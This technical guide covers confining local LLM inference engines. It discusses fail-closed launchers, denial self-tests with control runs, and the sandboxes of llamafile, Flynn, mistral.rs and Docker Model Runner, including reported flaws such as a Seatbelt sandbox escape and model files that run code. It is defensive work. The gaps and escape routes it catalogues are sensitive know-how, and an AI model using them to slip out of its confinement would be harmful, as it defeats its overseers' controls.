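Salaün advises developers to use whatever Landlock protection is available instead of refusing to start, because they often do not know which kernel their program will run on. An older copy of Salaün's documentation, in the Android KVM source code, adds that this avoids a choice between all the security features and none. The current documentation even tells most developers not to check whether the kernel has particular Landlock fixes. A program that turned off its sandbox because a fix was missing would be less safe than one that kept the imperfect sandbox.

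This argument is a good one when people will run the program anyway, but a launcher can also refuse to start the engine. People may also give the engine private prompts because they believe it cannot send them anywhere. If the launcher silently starts the engine without blocking outbound network access, they take a risk they did not agree to.

Refusing to start also makes the engine unavailable. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that denying access may no longer be enough to ensure safety now that computers control cars and planes. Most local engines don't control such machines, and when one refuses to start, the user has to fix the machine it runs on or use another one. If an important service depends on the engine's replies, its operators should prepare a second confined machine or a way to work without the engine. An unconfined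 engine is a poor backup because the fault that stopped the first engine may have come from an attack.

The most serious objection is that strict rules lead people to switch protection off. Saltzer and Schroeder made ease of use one of their eight principles for a related reason, so that people would apply protection routinely and correctly. For example, Apache Magpie's troubleshooting guide explains that signed Git commits have to run outside the Linux sandbox in some versions of the coding agent Claude Code, because the sandbox blocks the Unix socket they need. Hartherz, in *Claude Code Sandbox*, recommends allowing all Unix sockets because Claude Code otherwise cannot run the team's tests in the sandbox and would have to work outside it more often.

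These individual accounts do not show how common the problem is, and they concern agents that need new tools and connections throughout the day. An inference engine needs few permissions, and they rarely change, so most refusals should come at installation or after a system update. The objection is stronger for people who use a graphics processor, because a driver update can require new exceptions.

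Starting without isolation also has a drawback, but it is harder to notice. If the launcher refuses to start the engine, someone complains and the fault gets fixed. An engine started without a sandbox appears to work, so the fault may last for years.

Some programs offer both policies. *OpenAI4S* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific research agent that tests its sandbox at start-up. If the test fails, the agent reports that protection is degraded and continues in the default `auto` mode, but refuses to start in `enforce` mode. Claude Code also shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox cannot start, unless the user has set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true`, a setting Anthropic intends for managed installations.

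This compromise lets one program run on many machines and still serve people who need a guarantee. But users who never open the settings get the fail-open policy, and a warning helps them only if they read it. The choice may also cover only one of several protections. In OpenAI4S, the sandbox modes are separate from the screening for biological risks, which allows code to run if the screening model is unavailable.

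A launcher whose purpose is isolation should by default refuse to start the engine when isolation is not in force. A general chat program can reasonably start the engine by default and report what is missing, as long as it clearly marks the engine as unconfined and lets an administrator make it refuse instead.

### One policy on four machines

Suppose a company uses the policy above on four machines. The launcher has a set of mechanisms for each operating system and runs its self-tests every time.

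| Machine | What the launcher finds | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server with Linux 7.0, engine runs as a system service | Every restriction works | Starts |
| Laptop with Linux 6.1, ordinary user runs the launcher | Three required restrictions have no mechanism | Refuses before applying the sandbox |
| Mac with the custom Seatbelt profile | All required restrictions work, but both desired ones are missing | Starts and reports the two gaps |
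| Windows PC with a faulty firewall configuration | Set-up succeeds, but a test connection gets out | Refuses after the self-test |

The server's kernel has Landlock version 8. Salaün's documentation for that kernel describes restrictions on TCP but not UDP, so a launcher that relied on Landlock alone would have to refuse to start the engine. The seccomp filter blocks UDP, and systemd's address filter serves as a backup for blocking outbound traffic and also keeps other machines out. systemd may start a service even if the address filter has no effect, so the launcher has to test the filter before relying on it.

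The laptop produces the error message shown earlier. Its kernel also lacks Landlock's TCP rules, but the message omits egress because seccomp refuses all outgoing connections. Once an administrator installs the system service, the engine has its own account and a read-only file tree, so it can no longer empty the user's files or signal the user's programs. The address filter blocks traffic with other machines. The same launcher then starts the engine on the same kernel.

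On the Mac, only the profile blocks egress. The launcher monitors the engine's memory use but still reports the memory cap as missing because the kernel does not enforce it. If the company moved the cap to the required set, the launcher would refuse to start the engine on the Mac.

The Windows PC has a firewall fault like the one Forshaw found. The launcher creates the AppContainer without any network capabilities, and every call succeeds. A launcher that checked only for errors would start the engine with outbound network access. This launcher also runs a test program, whose connection reaches another machine, so the launcher removes the container and exits before the engine reads any of the weights file.

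## Testing that each denial holds

Only a test exposed the faulty firewall on the Windows PC. Fisa sets a similar criterion for Caleta, the launcher that checks a model's hash before it starts llama-server. The developers must show that the sandbox blocks an outbound connection and denies access to resources the engine is not permitted to use. An engine option such as `--offline` does not count as a sandbox.

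Caleta does not yet meet this criterion, which Fisa lists as future work. Its 22 unit tests passed, and so did a scripted test on Ubuntu, macOS and Windows. In that test, a short Python program stood in for llama-server and a 45-byte file for the model. Fisa also ran a real model on one Windows PC without using a graphics processor, and all 15 timed requests succeeded. None of these tests tried to get past a kernel restriction, because Caleta does not set any, so they are evidence that the launcher works but not that it confines the engine.

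### A test and a control run for each denial

Each self-test needs a control run that makes the same attempt from the same user account without the sandbox. If the control succeeds and the sandboxed attempt fails, the sandbox probably caused the failure.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) includes an exercise of this kind. The reader puts a canary, a harmless fake secret, in a file and adds a rule that forbids Claude Code from reading it. With the sandbox off, the rule stops the agent's file tool, but a script that the agent runs can still open the file. The reader then turns the sandbox on and changes nothing else, and the same script fails.

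| Denial | Attempt from inside | Pass | Control run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egress | Send a random number to a listener that the tester runs | The expected error, and nothing reaches the listener | The number arrives |
| File writes | Create a file, then change, empty, rename and delete a canary | Every attempt fails and the canary is unchanged | Every attempt works on a copy |
| Child processes | Create a child process, and run a small harmless program | Both fail | Both work |
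| Extra privileges | Linux and macOS: run a set-user-ID test program that prints its user. Windows: open another of the user's programs with write access | The program does not run as root, or Windows refuses access | The program prints "root", or Windows grants access |

The policy also restricts reads, so the tester should put a canary file in the home directory and try to read it from inside the sandbox.

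The Linux Test Project, a collection of kernel tests, has a good model for testing that outbound connections are blocked. *Add landlock08 test* (Cervesato, 2024) starts a server and connects to it without restrictions. It then applies a Landlock rule that allows connections only to that server's port. It checks that it can still connect there, and that connecting to another port fails with exactly EACCES, the error Landlock returns. It does this over both IPv4 and IPv6.

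An engine's egress test should also cover UDP and name lookups. A program can send a UDP message without an error even if nobody receives it, so the tester has to check whether the listener received it. For name lookups, the self-test can look up a random name in a domain whose name server the tester controls. The tester then checks that server's log, because a system service may have sent the query on the program's behalf.

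**File writes.** *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the software around AI agents, recommends testing every forbidden path in several ways, including renaming the file or its parent directory, moving another file into its place and creating links. In one of its examples, a program moves a login file into a directory it is allowed to read. Emptying a file needs its own test because a program can empty a file that it opens only for reading, as Salaün explains.

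**Child processes.** On Linux, the test program should make system calls directly. The Linux manual page *seccomp(2)* warns that the C library's `fork` function actually calls `clone`, so a test that uses the library does not test the filter's rule for `fork`. The page also describes x32, a variant of 64-bit Linux programs that has its own system call numbers but reports the same architecture as ordinary 64-bit programs. The architecture check in the worked filter therefore does not reject x32 programs. The filter needs another rule that refuses x32 calls, and the tests should check that rule on a kernel that supports x32.

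If the sandbox wrongly lets the test program run another program, the new program replaces the test program, so it should exit with a code that the launcher's parent process treats as a failure. Rules that kill the process also need a separate test process, because a successful test ends that process.

**Extra privileges.** A failed attempt to load a driver is not evidence about the sandbox, because an ordinary user cannot load one anyway. The set-user-ID program is a better test, but the worked policy forbids running other programs, so the kernel would refuse this one even if `no_new_privs` were missing. To test the flag itself, the developer has to allow that one program temporarily. Salaün warns against relying on the process's list of capabilities on kernels with Landlock version 12, because the list can include some that Landlock denies, so the test program has to try to use them.

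### Attempts that fail for the wrong reason

A false pass is an attempt that fails for some reason other than the sandbox. These are common causes:

| What happened | Why it looks like a pass | How to tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine is offline | The connection fails | The control fails too |
| Nothing is listening on the port | The connection fails with ECONNREFUSED | Run a listener and check the error code |
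| The name lookup failed | The program never tries to connect | Connect to a numeric address |
| The file is missing or belongs to someone else | The write fails | Use a canary that the test account owns |
| The test moved a file between two file systems | The move fails with EXDEV, which Landlock also returns for some forbidden moves | Run the control on the same paths |
| The test program crashed | It ends with an error code | Have it report each attempt separately |

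In Cervesato's test, nothing listens on the forbidden port, so connecting to it would fail even without Landlock. The test is still valid because it accepts only the error EACCES. A proposed change to the kernel's own tests, *selftests/landlock*, likewise includes a check for ECONNREFUSED.

Testers who run their own listener can be fairly sure whether egress is blocked, provided the listener is in the right place. The worked policies on Linux and macOS refuse even loopback connections, so a listener on the same machine can test them, even offline. On Windows, AppContainer blocks loopback separately from other network traffic. A loopback test could therefore pass on a PC with the firewall fault that Forshaw found, so the listener has to be on another machine.

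If the control cannot reach that machine, the result is inconclusive, and a fail-closed launcher should not start the engine. It should report a temporary fault, because the test may work once the network returns. This means that someone using a Windows laptop on a plane without a connection would be unable to start the engine.

A failed control can also reveal a fault in the test. Anjum (2023), in the mailing-list thread *Add network tests*, reported three failures in automated runs of Landlock's tests. Two of the failures occurred without a sandbox, so Landlock's restrictions could not have caused them.

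### Testing each layer

When two mechanisms enforce the same denial, a test may reach only one of them. In the Linux example, seccomp refuses `connect` with EPERM before Landlock checks the port, so the egress test would pass even if Landlock's TCP rule were missing. The developer should run the test again without the seccomp rule and expect EACCES from Landlock.

systemd's address filter needs a test before the launcher applies its own restrictions. The launcher can try to connect to a listener at an address other than 127.0.0.1. The filter may silently drop the traffic, in which case the attempt times out, so the listener's record is better evidence than the error code.

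A seccomp filter can return any error number its author chooses, and the manual page's example uses 99. During development, each rule can return a different number so that developers can tell which rule refused a call. The final tests should use the filter that users will get, because unusual error numbers can change how the engine behaves.

### Checking that the engine still works

A sandbox that stops llama-server from starting would pass every denial test. The developer also needs positive tests to check that the model loads, a completion returns and a local client can connect. The client should use the same route as real users, including the relay and bridge on Windows.

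These tests need a real weights file, because Caleta's 45-byte substitute does not exercise the code that parses one. A small model is enough. The model in Fisa's experiment is 491 MB, and llama-server was ready to answer in under a second on a four-core desktop processor.

Caleta's conformance command already checks the list of models, an ordinary reply and a reply that arrives in pieces. Longer tests should also cover rarely used features, such as cancelling a request or loading an image. The manual page warns that a seccomp filter can break rarely used code without anyone noticing during testing.

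### Inspecting a running engine

Self-tests usually run before the engine starts, so someone may later want to check that the engine itself is confined. On Linux, the Linux manual page *proc_pid_status(5)* lists the relevant fields in a process's status file. Each thread has its own copy, and this command reads them all for process 4312:

```
grep -HE '^(NoNewPrivs|Seccomp|Seccomp_filters|CapEff):' \
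  /proc/4312/task/*/status
```

Every thread should show `NoNewPrivs: 1`, `Seccomp: 2` (a filter is active) and a `CapEff` value of all zeros. The number of threads checked should match the `Threads` field. systemd's `PrivateDevices` setting installs its own seccomp filter, so `Seccomp` would be 2 even if the launcher's filter were missing. The `Seccomp_filters` count should therefore also be higher than it was before the launcher installed its filter.

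Reading these fields from outside is better than making the process query itself. Such a query can kill the process, as Cook explains in */proc/pid/status*, the kernel change that added the `Seccomp` field. A filter can also make the query return 0, as if seccomp were off.

The thread check matters most for engines that confine themselves. Fil-C, a version of C designed to prevent memory errors, starts background threads that would have no filter without special code. llamafile's test suite also checks every thread, according to *Security*. If seccomp's option to apply a filter to every thread fails because one thread cannot accept it, the call returns that thread's ID, a positive number, so a launcher that treats only negative results as errors would miss the failure.

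The status file has no field for Landlock, but Salaün describes log records that show what it refused. This one comes from a shell that tried to write to the system's list of users:

```
domain=1a6fdc679 blockers=fs.write_file path="/etc/passwd" dev="vda2" ino=143821
```

In a Landlock audit record, `domain` identifies the sandbox and `blockers` gives the restriction that refused the request. By default, Landlock stops logging refusals once the launcher replaces itself with the engine. To keep logging on, the launcher has to set `LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_LOG_NEW_EXEC_ON`, which requires Landlock ABI version 7 or later. For seccomp rules that return errors, the launcher has to request logging when it installs the filter, unless the system is already auditing the process.

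A log record is good evidence that a particular restriction worked, but a missing record does not mean the restriction failed. Linux can drop records when its queue is full and does not log certain permission checks. Reading the logs requires administrator rights, so an ordinary user's launcher cannot depend on them.

On macOS, this command shows sandbox refusals as they happen:

```
log stream --predicate 'sender == "Sandbox"'
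```

Activity Monitor can also show whether a process has a sandbox, but not what its profile allows. Seatbelt applies to the whole process, so there is no separate check for each thread.

On Windows, the launcher can query the engine's token, process settings and job:

| Query | Expected result in the worked example |
| --- | --- |
| `GetTokenInformation` | An AppContainer with the right SID and no capabilities |
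| `GetProcessMitigationPolicy` | No permission to create child processes |
| `QueryInformationJobObject` | One process at most, the memory cap, and kill-on-close |

A Windows thread normally uses its process's token but can temporarily use another. None of these queries checks the firewall. They would all return the expected results on the faulty PC, so the egress test is still necessary.

### Quick tests and a full release suite

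The tests at each start should be few and fast. On Linux and macOS, the launcher can run the controls itself before it applies the sandbox. It opens a loopback listener, connects to it and changes a canary file. Once confined, it tries the connection and the file change again, and also tries to create a child process and read the home-directory canary. Refused calls return almost immediately, so the tests add little to start-up time. The launcher must close the test listener before it starts the engine.

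The full suite should run for every release of the launcher or engine, and after changes to the operating system or graphics driver. Testing four denials on three systems, each with a confined attempt and a control run, takes at least 24 cases. Three positive tests on each system bring the total to at least 33.

More thorough tests quickly enlarge the matrix. Egress alone could have six variants: TCP and UDP over both IPv4 and IPv6, a name lookup and a loopback connection. The denial tests would then need 54 cases (3 systems × 9 attempts × 2 runs), before counting different kernel versions or graphics processors. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* also recommends timing how long a command takes to start with the full list of rules, and failing the test if that time grows.

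Much of this testing can run automatically. Fisa ran Caleta's scripted tests on GitHub's hosted Ubuntu, macOS and Windows machines. Those machines may differ from the users' own, so these runs do not replace the tests at each start.

An invented report for the 24 cases and the positive tests might look like this:

```
Launcher 2.3, llama-server b12700
Each denial: control run / confined attempt

                  Linux 7.0          macOS 26           Windows 11
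Egress            arrived / denied   arrived / denied   timeout / timeout
File writes       worked / denied    worked / denied    worked / denied
Child processes   worked / denied    worked / denied    worked / denied
Privileges        worked / denied    worked / denied    worked / denied

Model loads       yes                yes                yes
Completion        yes                yes                yes
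Local client      yes                yes                yes, by bridge
Threads checked   19 of 19           whole process      whole process

Denials confirmed: 11 of 12
Inconclusive:      Windows egress (control did not reach listener)
Result:            Linux and macOS ready; Windows on hold
```

The detailed log behind this report should include the exact error for each refusal and the mechanism that caused it. wal.sh's *Practical Agent Sandbox Configurations* likewise recommends describing where enforcement happens, because policies drift. Without the control run, the Windows timeout would have looked like a successful block. The developer has to fix the connection to the listener and repeat both runs before releasing the Windows version.

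## Judging released engines by how they are confined

Some engines come with a sandbox, which can save an administrator from writing a launcher. The administrator still has to check which process the sandbox confines, which of the four denials it enforces, and whether the engine still starts where the sandbox doesn't work. llamafile, Flynn, mistral.rs and Docker Model Runner all use kernel restrictions somewhere, but the engine in each can run with less protection than a user might assume.

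### llamafile

llamafile's sandbox uses two functions that originated in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers concentrate on security. `pledge` limits a program to named groups of system calls, and `unveil` limits it to a list of paths. On Linux, llamafile implements them with seccomp and Landlock, so neither needs administrator rights. `pledge` is on by default, and `unveil` applies only if the user adds `--confine-reads`. The restrictions depend on how the user starts the program, according to *Security*:

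| Mode | Network | Files | Starting programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server | Accepts connections but cannot open them | Reads only | Denied |
| Server with RPC, built-in tools or the proxy for outside tools | Accepts and opens connections | Reads only | Denied |
| Command line (`--cli`) | None | Reads only | Denied |
| Chat only (`--chat`) | None | Reads and writes | Denied |
| Chat and server combined (the default) | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Allowed |
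| Any mode with a GPU back end | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Allowed |

The plain server comes close to the policy in the worked example. A compromised server can read the user's SSH keys, but it has no connection of its own for sending them, so it could only put them in a reply. `--confine-reads` closes most of that gap by limiting reads to the executable, the directories that hold the weights and any optional extras, and two system files that the server needs if its host setting is a name instead of a number. Saving conversation state or a prompt cache adds write access, but only to the directories for those files.

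The sandbox also seems to start early enough to restrict the engine while it parses the weights, because llamafile's developers test that a model packed into the executable loads inside the sandbox.

The weakness is that llamafile still starts in many cases where these protections are missing. On macOS, Windows and every BSD system other than OpenBSD, the two functions do nothing. On Linux, the system call filter does nothing on ordinary PC processors before kernel 3.5, and Landlock does nothing before 5.13. GPU mode and the combined mode skip the sandbox on every system. If the weights are on a network drive or shared folder that Landlock cannot control, llamafile drops the read restriction and keeps the rest. In each case, it logs a message and carries on, so the policy is fail-open.

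GPU mode is the most serious exception, because llamafile's developers describe it as the common case in production. It has also become easier to encounter. Help Net Security's *Llamafile, Mozilla’s portable LLM runner, gets GPU support and a rebuilt core* reports that version 0.10.0 restored GPU support after a rebuild of the code had removed it, and that CUDA on Linux returned in February 2026. Anyone who wants the sandbox on a machine with a graphics card has to add `--gpu disable`.

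llamafile does refuse to start in one case. If the kernel rejects the system call filter, perhaps because an outer sandbox forbids it, the server exits with the error `pledge failed`. The documented remedy is `--unsecure`, which turns the filter off. That is reasonable inside an external launcher that already enforces the whole policy, but anywhere else it clears the error by removing the protection.

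llamafile's tests are better than its start-up policy. Unit tests on Linux check that each set of restrictions allows what it should and blocks the rest. Other tests start a real server and check that it still completes prompts, that `--confine-reads` blocks reads which the default allows, and that `--unsecure` really removes the sandbox. The last two work as control runs.

All of this protects the user from a hostile weights file or request, but not from a hostile llamafile. A llamafile can contain both the engine and the weights, and whoever built it could have removed the sandbox. The llamafile project's developers advise running a llamafile from an untrusted source inside another sandbox, such as a virtual machine. It is usually simpler to get the llamafile program from the project and load the untrusted weights as a separate file.

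### Flynn

Flynn is a small open-source runtime for AI agents, and the Go package discussed in earlier sections is its sandbox. Version 0.1.2, from July 2026, can run an agent's commands and start a model server. The latest version of Flynn no longer contains this package, so current behaviour may differ.

Flynn's developers sort code by how far they trust it, and each level has a minimum strength of isolation. The documentation on pkg.go.dev describes three levels:

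| Trust level | Example | Minimum isolation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted | Flynn's built-in tools | A working directory and a clean environment |
| Semi-trusted | A script that the model wrote | Kernel restrictions on files and system calls |
| Untrusted | Downloaded weights that an engine parses | A virtual machine with its own kernel |

Putting weights in the strictest category is unusual, since most people think of a model as data. The developers put them there because engines have a history of flaws that let a weights file run code.

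Their rule against silent downgrades is the fail-closed principle from "Starting the engine only when isolation is in force". Flynn picks the strongest sandbox on the machine that meets the minimum, and refuses to run the code if there is none. It treats a sandbox that doesn't declare its strength as the weakest kind. Flynn also marks the refusal as a policy decision rather than a temporary fault, so that other programs don't retry.

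Flynn makes an exception to this rule for the kernel restrictions it applies by default. If the kernel cannot set them up, Flynn runs the command without them. It refuses only when it cannot set up a restriction that the calling program explicitly requested. The developers argue that a default has to work on every machine, whereas a caller who asks for a restriction by name is relying on it. This is sensible for an agent's ordinary commands, but a program that starts an engine should always request the restrictions explicitly.

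On Windows, Flynn starts programs in an AppContainer through a call that waits for them to finish, which doesn't work for a server that has to keep running in the background. Flynn therefore refuses to start the server if the caller explicitly asked for confinement, and starts it without kernel restrictions if the caller relied on the default. The refusal is inconvenient for Windows users, but it prevents them from mistaking an unconfined engine for a confined one.

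Flynn can confine a background server on Linux and macOS, but its confinement is weaker than llamafile's. The server cannot change files outside its working directory or make certain dangerous system calls, but it can still read every file the user can read, and Flynn leaves its network access open. A compromised engine could therefore send the user's SSH keys to another machine. Flynn's developers treat blocking outbound traffic as a separate policy for the caller to add.

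For the same reason, the sandbox strength that Flynn reports doesn't cover network access. A sandbox can count as kernel-confined even with all outgoing connections open. Anyone who uses Flynn's levels as a set of requirements has to list limits on outgoing connections separately.

Flynn's virtual machines solve this problem. Flynn will not start one for untrusted code unless the request denies egress, caps the memory and makes every shared folder read-only. Clients reach the server through a forwarded loopback port, so the guest system needs no outgoing network access. But Flynn doesn't include the virtualization software or a guest system, and an untrusted model won't run without them.

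The trust check is also a separate function that the calling program has to call. The documentation for the ordinary background server gives an engine parsing untrusted weights as an example, though the trust table would require a virtual machine for one. A reviewer should therefore confirm that every path that starts an engine calls the check.

### mistral.rs

mistral.rs is an inference engine with a detailed sandbox, but the sandbox doesn't confine the engine. It confines a separate Python process that runs code written by the model. The mistral.rs documentation recommends that anyone who needs strong protection also isolate the engine itself, with a container or virtual machine, an account with few rights, and limited outgoing connections.

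For example, `--sandbox-network none` cuts the Python code off from the network, but web search still works because the server performs it. A malicious weights file that took over the server would have that network access too.

The sandbox is still a useful example of offering both start-up policies. In `auto` mode, the default for the command line and configuration file, mistral.rs uses whatever protection is available. In `on` mode, it gives an error if file or network isolation is missing.

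| Situation | `auto` | `on` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windows | Warns and runs the code without a sandbox | Error |
| Linux without user namespaces, code limited to loopback | Continues without a private network | Error |
| Linux without seccomp, code denied all network access | Continues with the network open | Error |
| Linux without control groups, which cap a group of processes | Skips those caps silently | Not among the documented errors |
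| macOS, with memory and process caps set | Ignores the caps | Ignores the caps |

The second row matters because loopback is the default network setting. mistral.rs enforces it on Linux with a private network, and its system call filter blocks only two unusual kinds of socket in this mode. If a machine doesn't let ordinary users create the private network, the Python code can apparently connect to the internet even though the setting is still `loopback`. The `none` setting avoids this problem.

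`on` is the better choice for anyone who relies on the sandbox, but the error occurs when the Python tool initializes, so it protects only that tool and doesn't affect how the engine runs. An environment variable can also turn the sandbox off if the command used to start mistral.rs doesn't include a sandbox setting.

Developers who call mistral.rs from their own Python programs get no sandbox unless they supply a policy. Even with a policy, the `strict` option listed in mistral.rs' *Code execution* is off by default and, judging by its name, does the same job as `on`. The same model-written code can therefore run in a sandbox when someone starts mistral.rs from the command line, but with all of the user's rights when an application embeds it.

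### Docker Model Runner

Docker Model Runner downloads models and runs them with llama.cpp or another engine, which Docker calls a back end. On Macs and Windows PCs, Docker Desktop keeps containers inside a virtual machine, but many of the engines run directly on the user's system. Docker explained in mid-2025 that passing a GPU into the virtual machine would have been impossible or very unreliable.

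Docker's engineers acknowledged the risk and were still planning a sandbox. They thought the risk was lower because Docker supplied the models and because inference is mostly arithmetic. But an engine does other work before the arithmetic starts, such as reading the model's files, and three of the flaws described below had nothing to do with arithmetic.

Docker released Model Runner for general use on August 28, 2025. Its code history shows that it merged a sandbox for llama.cpp on macOS and Windows five days later (Docker, 2025), and its release notes show that the sandbox reached users on September 11 in Docker Desktop 4.46.0.

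Version 4.46.0 was also the first to turn Model Runner on by default, so many people who never ran a model were exposed to its flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-28400* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one flaw with a severity score of 7.5. Anyone who could reach Model Runner, including a program in an ordinary container, could pass options to llama.cpp without a password and use them to overwrite files, including the virtual disk that holds all of a user's containers. In some configurations, and with some action by the user, an attacker could also escape from a container.

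llama.cpp had been in a sandbox for about five months by then, so the sandbox apparently allowed writes that the engine didn't need. A ban on all file writes, as in the worked example, would have prevented the damage whatever options the attacker chose. INCIBE gives Docker Desktop 4.61.0 as the first fixed version, but Docker's own announcement names 4.62.0, released on February 23, 2026. The later version is the safer minimum.

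Docker (2026) announced the vllm-metal back end for Macs on February 26. It ran without a sandbox, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5817* (2026), and always let models run Python code bundled with them. The MLX back end, also for Macs, had no sandbox either. According to the entry for CVE-2026-5843 in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, MLX-LM ran a Python file named in the model's configuration and had no setting to prevent this.

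With either back end, a program in a container could have Model Runner download a malicious model and then request a reply from it. The model's code then ran on the Mac itself with the user's rights. Unlike in the Transformers flaw, denying egress would not have stopped the code from running, because the code was in the model's own files. Denying egress and file writes would still have limited the damage.

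Docker fixed the vllm-metal flaw on April 7 in version 4.68.0, about six weeks after the first affected release. The MLX flaw affected versions from 4.56.0 until Docker fixed it on April 27 in version 4.71.0. Between the February fix and those releases, Docker also fixed a flaw in the part of Model Runner that contacts model registries. The flaw let attackers send requests to addresses of their choice (CVE-2026-33990). An engine's sandbox does not prevent such requests, because this downloader needs network access and runs outside the sandbox.

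The macOS sandbox also had a vulnerability, ZDI-26-451. Nitesh Surana of TrendAI Research found that the inference server's Seatbelt profile allowed too much. An attacker who had already taken over the server could escape the sandbox and run code with the user's rights (Zero Day Initiative, *Docker Desktop for macOS Inference Server Permissive Allow List Sandbox Escape Vulnerability*, 2026). Docker received Surana's report on February 25, and the advisory came out on July 23. The advisory identifies the fix by a source code change rather than a version number, so an administrator has to check that the installed version includes that change.

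ZDI-26-451 is less serious by itself than the two back-end flaws, because the attacker needs another flaw to get into the server first. But a sandbox exists to contain an attacker who has already got in. Self-tests for the four denials might not have found the hole, since they try obvious routes and a permissive profile can leave an indirect one. Someone also has to read the profile rule by rule and ask what an attacker could do with each permission.

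### A policy for every back end

For at least two months in 2026, Docker Desktop could run llama.cpp in a sandbox and another engine without one on the same Mac. A user who read in the release notes that Docker had sandboxed llama.cpp could easily have assumed the protection covered the whole product.

This kind of gap can arise when developers write a policy for one engine and later add others. In December 2025, the only ready-made configuration in Docker's sandbox package was for llama.cpp, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev. Each new back end needed its own configuration, because a Python engine reads different files and uses different system services.

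A launcher can make the omission impossible by looking up the policy under the back end's name and refusing to start any engine that has no entry. In outline:

```
policy = policies.find(backend.name, operating_system)
if policy is missing:
    refuse("no sandbox policy for " + backend.name)
start_confined(backend, policy)
```

The developer who adds an engine then finds out on the first attempt that it needs a policy. A policy entry that allows everything would still be accepted, so the release tests must also cover every back end. The 24 denial cases in the previous section become 72 if three engines run on all three systems.

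Administrators face the same problem after installation, because Model Runner can download additional engine programs when a user turns on a feature such as CUDA support. A machine that passed its tests may later have another engine. An organisation that has tested only llama.cpp should block other engines until it has tested them.

### What Docker promises now

Docker's current documentation describes a different arrangement for each system, and they are far from equal.

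On Linux, Model Runner and its engines run together in a container. This hides the user's files from the engine unless someone shares them with the container. But Model Runner has to download models, so the container needs outgoing network access. The engine presumably has it too, unless Docker restricts the engine further inside the container.

On macOS, the engines that run outside a container run under Seatbelt, which can enforce nearly the whole policy. How much it enforces depends on Docker's profile, and the record so far is a good reason to test that each denial works.

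On Windows, Docker relies on job objects to confine these engines. A job object can provide only one of the four denials, the ban on child processes. Docker calls the engines "sandboxed" on both systems, although a compromised engine on Windows could do much more harm than one under a good Seatbelt profile.

Model Runner still has no password. Any client that can reach it, including any container on the same Docker network, can make it download and load a model. An attacker who controls one of those containers can therefore have it load a hostile weights file without persuading the user to install it. Since version 4.71.0, Model Runner has been off by default, which protects everyone who doesn't use it. But turning it on now also opens its port on the host, which used to be a separate choice, so other programs on the machine can reach it too.

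### llama.cpp, Ollama, LM Studio and vLLM

llama.cpp's maintainers tell users to sandbox the engine, so nobody should count on a standard build to do it for them. The container isolation they have added covers only the tools that a model can call. The developers have since changed the name of its settings from "sandbox" to "isolate", according to 0dev's *llama.cpp b10328 Released with Docker-Based Tool Isolation*.

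It is less clear whether Ollama, LM Studio and vLLM apply a kernel sandbox to their engines. Ollama and vLLM use separate processes, which are not a sandbox in themselves. LM Studio reportedly supports MXC, but that support may not extend to its engine. It is safest to treat all three as unconfined until a check of the installed version shows otherwise.

On Linux, this takes a few minutes. The user starts the engine from an ordinary shell, loads a model and finds the process that has the weights in memory. If that is process 4312, these commands show its restrictions and compare its namespaces with the shell's:

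```
grep -E '^(NoNewPrivs|Seccomp):' /proc/4312/status
readlink /proc/4312/ns/{user,net,mnt}
readlink /proc/$$/ns/{user,net,mnt}
```

If both fields are 0 and the namespaces match, the engine has no seccomp filter and no private network or file tree. Without `no_new_privs`, it cannot have restricted itself with Landlock either. An administrator may still have confined it with AppArmor or SELinux, which `ps -Z` would show. Any other result means only that some restriction exists, and the denial tests are needed to identify it.

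The previous section gives the equivalent checks for macOS and Windows. On every system, the user has to check the engine's process, not just the chat window's.

### Choosing between them

For a CPU server on a recent Linux kernel, llamafile with `--confine-reads` comes closest to the worked policy without an external launcher. The administrator should still check for the filter after each start, because llamafile would run without it. An external launcher is better for GPU use and for any engine on macOS or Windows, because none of these engines reliably enforces all four denials in those cases.

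| Product | System | Denials in force | When isolation is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| llamafile server on a CPU | Linux | Egress, file writes, child processes and new privileges; reads optional | Logs a message and starts; refuses if the kernel rejects the filter |
| llamafile with a GPU, or in combined mode | All | None | Logs a message and starts |
| llamafile, any mode | macOS, Windows | None | Logs a message and starts |
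| Flynn, confined background server | Linux, macOS | File writes outside its directory, and dangerous system calls; egress open | Refuses if the caller asked for confinement, otherwise starts |
| Flynn, confined background server | Windows | None | Refuses if the caller asked for confinement, otherwise starts |
| Flynn, virtual machine for untrusted code | Any with suitable virtualization software | Egress and writes to the host, plus a separate kernel | Refuses |
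| mistral.rs, the engine | All | None from its Python sandbox | Starts; the user has to add isolation |
| mistral.rs, Python written by the model | Linux, macOS | Most file access; egress according to the setting | `auto` continues, `on` gives an error |
| Docker Model Runner | Linux | Those of its container; egress probably open | Not documented |
| Docker Model Runner | macOS | Those in Docker's Seatbelt profile, which need testing | Not documented |
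| Docker Model Runner, engines outside a container | Windows | Child processes at most, plus resource caps | Not documented |
| llama.cpp | All | None to rely on | The maintainers tell users to add a sandbox |
| Ollama, LM Studio, vLLM | All | Unconfirmed | Check the running process |

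## Deciding when a shared kernel is not enough

Every sandbox described so far relies on the host's kernel, which the confined engine still calls. When the kernel accepts a call, it runs its own code with full rights over the machine. If that code has a flaw, a compromised engine may be able to overwrite the kernel's memory, including the records of each process's restrictions. It can then become root and ignore all four denials.

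A shared kernel exposes a lot of code. According to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), Linux has about 340 system calls backed by tens of millions of lines of C, and Docker's default filter blocks only 40 to 50 of those calls. Seatbelt and AppContainer have the same limit because the engine still calls the host's kernel.

### How often kernels and drivers fail

Attackers use such flaws. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026) reports that they were already exploiting Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431, score 7.8) when details of its successor, Dirty Frag, came out in May. Dirty Frag let an ordinary user become root on most Linux distributions, and a working exploit was public before the patches. *Organizations Warned of 3 Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity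 agency CISA added three Linux kernel flaws to its list of flaws under attack in September.

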